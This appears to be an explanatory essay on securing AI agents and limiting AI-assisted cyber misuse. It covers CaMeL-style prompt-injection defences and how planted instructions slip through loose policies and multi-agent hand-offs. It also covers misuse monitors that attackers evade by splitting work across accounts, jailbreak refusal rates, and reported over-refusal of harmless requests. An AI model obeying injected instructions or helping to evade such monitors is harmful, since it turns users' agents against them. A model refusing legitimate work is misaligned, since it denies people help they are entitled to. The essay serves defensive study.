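Restrictions don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested data-flow controls on five models and reports an average gain of 12.7% in task success on AgentDojo and a 23.7% drop in successful attacks. Task success probably rose in part because a hijacked agent often fails to do what its user wanted. Not every model improved, however. Kimi K2.5 already performed nearly perfectly without the controls, which blocked every attack on it but also some safe actions.

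### Six ways to build a narrower agent

CaMeL is one of six designs in a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Willison summarises the paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). All six designs follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

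| Design | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The agent chooses an action but never sees the result | Reading emails or web pages |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its actions before reading anything untrusted | Changing its plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Passing on details from the documents |
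| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads and returns placeholders | Letting the planner see the text it is handling |
| Code-then-execute | CaMeL's design, with a program and labelled data | Adding steps that the program doesn't contain |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the agent writes its answer | Referring back to those words |

The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and their designs prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. A company might therefore replace one agent that does everything with several that each do one job. An agent that can only mark invoices as relevant or irrelevant gives a hijacker very few options.

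Even a narrow channel can carry harmful content. In one of the paper's case studies, the proposed design lets a programming agent see only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether a creative attacker could still fit a damaging suggestion into a name that short.

### Policies that are too loose

CaMeL's guarantee covers the plan, but the safety of the data depends on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much the policies matter, using attacks that mostly tried to make a model take false values from the material it read.

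| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict policies | 0% |

The normal policies achieved little because they follow a value only when the program copies it or calculates with it. Suppose a program sends a report to the whole company if an email contains the word "urgent". The word never appears in the report, but whoever wrote the email decided where the report went. Strict policies track that influence too. According to the study, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

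*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off, while CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on. In another case, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that did so, and whoever wrote the file therefore controlled the agent.

It isn't obvious who should write an agent's policies. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may do something different each time. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to post a comment on a problem report and then to summarise the same report. The agent needs permission to write in the comment box for the first request, but only to read the page for the second. Somebody has to work out the right permissions for every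 request. If a model does this, its context may already contain untrusted text by the time the second request arrives.

### Gaps between agents

Complete mediation is also harder when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction among the applicants' records. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and so also emailed the summary to an outsider.

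They then prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another. Every check in the example worked as designed, but none covered the point where one agent's data became another's instructions.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately and to keep the labels attached. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL, and none with the remedy. The remedy lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points. The attack results are weaker evidence than the proof because they come from a fixed set of attacks. None of those attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence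 that GPT-5.5 is immune.

When an agent operates a screen, a policy can't sensibly permit or forbid a click at a certain position, since the same click might close a window or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A message to delete an account has much the same form whichever clicks led to it, so the check doesn't depend on them. But it covers only what happens in the browser.

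### Harm within the rules

An agent can also do harm with authority that it needs. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, an attacker plants praise for one hotel in the reviews of another. In TACIT's only recorded failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the rival hotel's name appeared in the answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL and FIDES run into similar cases, and treats them as a general limit of information-flow control, because the user had asked for the reviews.

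Foerster and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem. Their plans included a step for closing cookie notices, since so many websites have them. An advertisement that imitated such a notice could lead the agent to a website the attacker chose. The agent was still following its plan, and the attacker had only influenced which branch it took. Extra checks by other models did not reliably stop these attacks.

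Adversaries can therefore still substitute one attack for another within whatever authority the agent keeps. For example, if an agent is allowed to pay suppliers, an adversary who can't change the agent's plan may still be able to send it a false invoice. A policy that limits payments to known suppliers and modest amounts would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Many policies leave doubtful cases to the user. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users tire of too many approval requests, and Willison fears that they will end up saying yes to everything. If a user correctly rejects 98% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one of 35 gets through is just over half. Asking for approval thus replaces a firm limit with a control that an adversary can beat by trying again. Stricter policies make this worse if they produce more requests, so an organisation may do better to refuse some actions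 outright than to ask about them.

### When the adversary owns the agent

CaMeL and similar designs protect agents whose owners choose to install them, but an adversary who runs an agent on another computer has no reason to do so. That agent's plan is malicious from the start, so nobody needs to hijack it. The defender can still limit what the agent reaches after it breaks in by applying least privilege to the target's accounts, programs and machines.

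If a company has 1,000 employee accounts and 200 of them can open the payroll database, an adversary who steals ten accounts at random has about an 89% chance of getting at least one that can open it. If the company limits access to the five accounts that need it, the chance falls to about 5%. These chances are the same whether the adversary got the passwords through deceptive emails, malware or a purchase from another criminal.

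An agent that steals accounts more efficiently reduces this benefit. With 100 stolen accounts, the chance of reaching payroll would be about 41% even after the change. The company could respond by requiring two independent keys for one action, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. If opening the database required two of the five accounts, the chance would fall to about 8%.

These figures assume that an intruder can't use one stolen account to take over another. Intruders often move from machine to machine until they reach one that holds something more useful. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them, so that an intruder who controls the reception desk's computer, for example, can't contact the payroll server. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that designers can use least privilege to decide where to put such "firewalls". If nobody's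 work requires two machines to communicate, the company can remove the connection between them, which also removes every path an intruder could take through it.

Work requires some connections, and an adversary can use any that remain. For example, somebody has to run the payroll, so at least one account can always reach payroll data. Segmentation is most useful when it leaves few enough routes for the defender to watch and protect each one. The defender also has to keep removing permissions that people no longer need, because an old permission is as useful to an intruder as a current one.

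### Flaws in the software that enforces the limits

An operating system, a network firewall or CaMeL's interpreter can block a request only if its own code works correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had found unauthorised ways into every general-purpose system they tried, including some designed with security as an important goal. A flaw in the enforcing software creates a path that doesn't appear on any map of permissions. In the attack-path models, *C′* then falls from infinity to the cost of finding and using the flaw.

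The effort needed to defeat a control is hard to estimate. An engineer can calculate how long it takes to try every four-letter password. But Saltzer and Schroeder note that guessing may be useless against a well-designed access check, so the adversary has to look for a programming error, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Agents have probably shortened the search, judging by the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in Irregular's tests.

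One flaw can also remove many limits at once. If a single operating system separates a hundred programs from one another, an error in it may give an intruder access to all of them, even if the administrator chose every permission well. Partly for this reason, another of the eight principles is to minimize shared mechanisms.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise keeping the enforcing software small and simple enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely reveals errors of this kind. CaMeL has an advantage here over a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, because engineers can inspect its interpreter like any other program. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. However, most organisations also depend on operating systems and network equipment whose software is far too large to inspect this way. They have to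 install patches as their suppliers find flaws, and until they install a patch, an intruder who knows about the flaw may be able to bypass the permissions altogether.

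## Controls on access to models and on scarce inputs

A company can limit what an intruder's agent reaches inside its network, but it can't choose which model the intruder uses. AI providers have some influence over that because they can refuse requests, close accounts, check who their customers are and hold back new models. Banks, governments and equipment suppliers control other things an adversary may need. All these controls work only if the adversary can't get the same thing elsewhere, as the spammers found when banks closed their accounts.

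### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A filter that judges one request at a time is itself a point mitigation. It can stop a plainly harmful request, but many steps of an attack look like ordinary computer work. A question about an error message reads the same whether a student, an administrator or an intruder sends it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated early on that adversaries can do harm with several models even if each one is safe alone. Adversaries can also spread the work over many requests or accounts, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did in 2025.

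Researchers have responded by giving monitors more context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the single harmful request as the only case in which a monitor needs no context. It also points out that an agent working through a larger harmful task typically does something harmful, such as taking credentials, several steps before it finishes. A monitor that follows the whole task could act on that step without knowing the final goal.

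Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested monitors that use each person's history. The system scores every request, keeps up to 30 of that user's most suspicious ones, and gives them to a language model that looks for a harmful pattern. Given one harmful and one harmless user, the better of two monitors ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it judged requests separately. Guessing would give 50%. The other monitor improved only from 76% to 79%. An attacker who adapted to the monitors could still make them raise more false alarms, and the method works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person.

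An adversary who uses several accounts removes that knowledge. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts as it arrives. Once a group contains enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the relevant conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic gets through with almost no extra delay because the language model reads so few conversations.

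The researchers hid attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| Separate conversations | 85% | 9.01% |
| Across accounts | 85% | 4.30% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so some of these attackers might have finished by trying again. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more harmless traffic than this test did.

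Even the better false alarm rate would be hard to tolerate on a real service. If 100 conversations in a million are part of an attack, a monitor that wrongly refuses 4.3% of the rest will interrupt about 43,000 harmless conversations. Even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, only about one refusal in 430 will be correct. A provider can't ban everyone such a monitor flags, so it needs milder responses or further checks. The test used a small, fairly old model as the judge, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

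Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to detect, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt in different accounts. Reuse had also exposed Lockheed Martin's intruder in 2009. Brown and colleagues write that their method "does not solve" the problem, since an adversary who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still complete some of the work.

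No company can monitor the requests that an adversary sends to another company. The Frontier Model Forum recommends secure channels for sharing information about misuse, but notes that law, privacy and commercial secrecy hinder such sharing. Without these channels, an adversary who divides the work between two providers may look fairly harmless to both.

### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its safeguards in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company assesses the risk of misuse across a whole operation because a user can combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts, products and tools.

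| Safeguard | What it examines | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The request and the conversation | The model declines or gives a safe answer |
| Activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses | Patterns inside the model as it writes | Output pauses until a second check clears or blocks it |
| Topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor | Messages in every conversation | The monitor blocks high-risk answers |
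| Account review | Behaviour over time | Extra monitoring, tighter limits, suspension or a ban |
| Vetted access | Who the user is and what the work is for | Approved users get help that others don't |

The account-level measures deal most directly with misuse that is split into pieces. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company improved how its safeguards handle context from other conversations and gave the monitors of high-risk users more context. The model also refuses a wider range of security questions from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to recognise every piece of an attack. Once a few pieces have made an account look suspicious, the adversary gets less help with the rest, at least until they open another account.

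Some accounts belong to companies that have built services on OpenAI's models and may have thousands of customers. These companies can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest. OpenAI still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", since attackers and defenders often ask for the same things.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes the 91.5% more credible as a measure of Astra itself.

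The same figure understates how well the whole service resists these prompts, because the test left out the classifiers and account reviews. It is also little help in predicting the success of an adversary who can write new prompts. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an adversary who tried eight would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past the refusals. Those odds might be higher if the adversary adapted the prompts after each failure, or lower if the account came under review.

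OpenAI's testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These results are more useful than the refusal rate for judging how much work an adversary would face, although OpenAI did not publish how long the successful attacks took to find.

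A refusal rate also doesn't count misuse that an adversary splits into permitted questions, because answering each one is not an error. It doesn't measure what the adversary does after a refusal either, and they might simply ask a different model.

### Vetted users and everyone else

Security professionals often have to do what attackers do. To convince a software supplier that a flaw is serious, for example, a researcher may write a proof of concept, a small program that shows how to exploit it. OpenAI offers approved defenders a less restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

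Ordinary access therefore blocks nearly all of this defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges the problem and describes a further tier, Daybreak Red, with models OpenAI trained specifically for authorised security research. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Guru and colleagues describe, similarly lets defenders continue with higher-risk work that could be attack or defence.

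Vetting bases the access decision on the person rather than the request, which helps because a person's purpose often distinguishes attack from defence. It also gives adversaries a reason to become approved users, impersonate them or steal their access. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, that legitimate organisations may have dishonest staff, and that providers can't easily vet large numbers of people by hand. OpenAI includes stolen identities in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue members to turn on stronger account security. It also keeps some limits on what these members can do. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

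Much of the burden of vetting falls on people who don't pass it. The Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, and they may also have the fewest other ways to find flaws in their systems. A hobbyist who maintains a widely used program has no security department to vouch for them.

OpenAI warned before the release that the checks might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. In biology, the testing organisation SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Account monitoring also reduces privacy, because a provider has to keep and compare records of what many innocent people asked.

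### A pause on new releases

Anthropic took a more drastic step on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A pause has an advantage over a filter because the company doesn't have to work out which requests are harmful. An adversary can't get an answer from an unreleased model by rewording the question or opening more accounts. But a pause doesn't withdraw models already on sale, and other companies can keep releasing theirs. It therefore denies adversaries only the capabilities that Anthropic's unreleased model has beyond the best one available to them, which could be a great deal if the new model is far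 ahead.

Restricting a model's general release also denies defenders its added capability unless they get early access. Giving the model to vetted defenders first would let them find flaws before attackers do, though it would also make their accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic made a similar choice with Project Glasswing, studying its most capable model's offensive abilities before making the model widely available.

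### Whether the model is a chokepoint

Every attack by an AI agent needs some model, but a particular company's model is a chokepoint only if the adversary can't steal access to it and no other model they can afford is capable enough for the attack.

Attackers can bypass checks on new customers by stealing access from existing ones. Anthropic describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. They took AI access keys, which let software use a provider's models, from their victims. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued other attacks. Because the key belonged to a legitimate customer, the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another breach went from first access to bulk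 data theft in hours.

Adversaries may also substitute an older model from the same company. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The operations it described used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic points to Mythos's strong cyber safeguards, but the pattern would look the same if adversaries had found the other models good enough, or if Anthropic had failed to detect misuse of the newer ones. If the safeguards did push adversaries towards weaker models, they reduced the capability available to those adversaries only by the difference between the models.

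Adversaries can also get around one company's controls by using another company's service, since FAR.AI found that the safeguards on some leading models cost very little to break. They can instead choose a model without such safeguards, as many of the ARTEX attackers did, or download an open-weight model.

Adversaries don't need the newest model to write a deceptive email or adapt a known attack, so its refusals add almost no effort for those who are ready to switch to another model. The refusals can still stop a person who has only one account and little determination.

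Safeguards on models can keep more of their value when the task is harder. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. An adversary who needed Astra's level of ability in September 2026 had very few models to choose from, so a safeguard on those models could have kept most of its value. If open-weight models stay four to five months behind on cyber tasks, one with Astra's abilities would arrive in January or early February 2027. The safeguards could stay useful for longer if open models take more time to match this latest jump, or lose their value sooner if someone with more skill or patience got the same result from a weaker model.

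A strong safeguard on a leading model can therefore lose value without anyone breaking it. In the attack-path models, *d* stays the same, but *C′* falls each time someone releases a comparable model without equivalent protection. Tests of the original safeguard would not show this decline.

### Model, target or time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Whether text is harmful depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually doesn't have that information. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and the dangerous part of a fraudulent one is often the attachment or the website it links to. An email service or browser can check those no matter which model or person wrote the message.

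Agents weaken part of this argument. A model asked to write one email has little context, but an agent carrying out an attack has to read the target's responses and decide what to do next. The provider can see much of this, which is how Anthropic recognised GTG-1002's campaign. However, the argument about substitution has become stronger since 2024, because open-weight models can now do more of the work where no provider can see it.

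The case for safeguards at the model is partly that a few companies run the most capable models, while millions of organisations are possible targets and many are slow to install patches. One improvement by a provider protects all of them against attackers who depend on that provider's model. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This argument is most convincing for abilities that only a few models have, because one developer's safeguards can't stop attackers from using a downloadable model that already has the ability they need.

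Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a third view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She expects dangerous abilities to spread, because building a model with a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. But after the first model gains an ability, it takes time before almost anyone can use it. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments and companies should use it to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wants to slow the growth of abilities so that work on preventing harm can catch up.

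These positions can be combined. Safeguards at the model can keep an ability from most adversaries for some months, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to secure the targets. OpenAI's staged release of Astra follows this pattern. The company planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work before extending it to more defenders.

The main difficulty is that the delay may be too short, especially if open models keep catching up faster. A software company that can find and fix its flaws in six weeks gains a lot from a four-month delay. A hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment is still exposed for about 20 months after the delay ends. The hospital would make better use of the four months by isolating its old equipment from the rest of the network than by starting to replace it.

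How to divide the effort therefore depends on the attack. Another month of work on one model's refusals will protect few targets if several unprotected models can already do the task, but it might protect nearly everyone for a while if only two or three models can do it.

### What an agent cannot supply

Models are becoming easier to replace, but some attacks also need things that no model can produce. An agent can plan a delivery, for example, but somebody has to receive the parcel.

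Proof of identity is the most common requirement of this kind, and some versions are already weak. In one breach, ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. A check that requires only an identity number or card details relies on information that criminals hold in bulk. A check that requires the person to appear in person, or to use a device that the issuer can cancel, is harder to pass with stolen data, but it is also harder for honest people who live far from an office or lack the right documents.

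Identity checks and account monitoring can make each other more effective. Suppose an adversary needs answers to 60 suspicious requests. Without monitoring, one account is enough. If monitoring closes each account after five such requests, the adversary needs twelve. Opening twelve ordinary accounts takes two hours, at ten minutes each, while twelve false identities good enough to pass a strict check cost $6,000, at $500 each.

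| | No account monitoring | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sign-up | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Strict identity check | $500 | $6,000 |

Neither control alone would be much of an obstacle to a serious criminal, but together they multiply the cost. An adversary with a stolen access key pays neither amount until the provider cancels the key. Both controls also become irrelevant once an open-weight model can answer the 60 requests, so a provider would be unwise to treat them as a substitute for defences at the target.

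Some adversaries also need money. Agents helped ShinyHunters affiliates steal data, but the affiliates still needed victims to pay them and a way to receive the payment. Payment controls can make this kind of crime less profitable, but they don't help people whose records have already leaked, and they don't apply to an espionage group that wants the information itself.

Physical requirements vary even more. OpenAI considers practical laboratory skill one of the main obstacles to biological attacks. It restricts its models' advice because that advice could help people learn the skill faster, but someone would still have to obtain materials and equipment and do the work by hand. Suppliers can therefore check buyers regardless of which model gave the advice. Most computer intrusions have no physical stage, since the adversary can do everything remotely.

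Defenders can sometimes add a physical stage. A company might require an employee to touch a security device before making a large payment, or keep a backup copy of its files disconnected from any network. A remote agent can't touch the device or connect the backup. It may be able to persuade an employee to do so, and the company then depends on that employee checking the request with someone they know.
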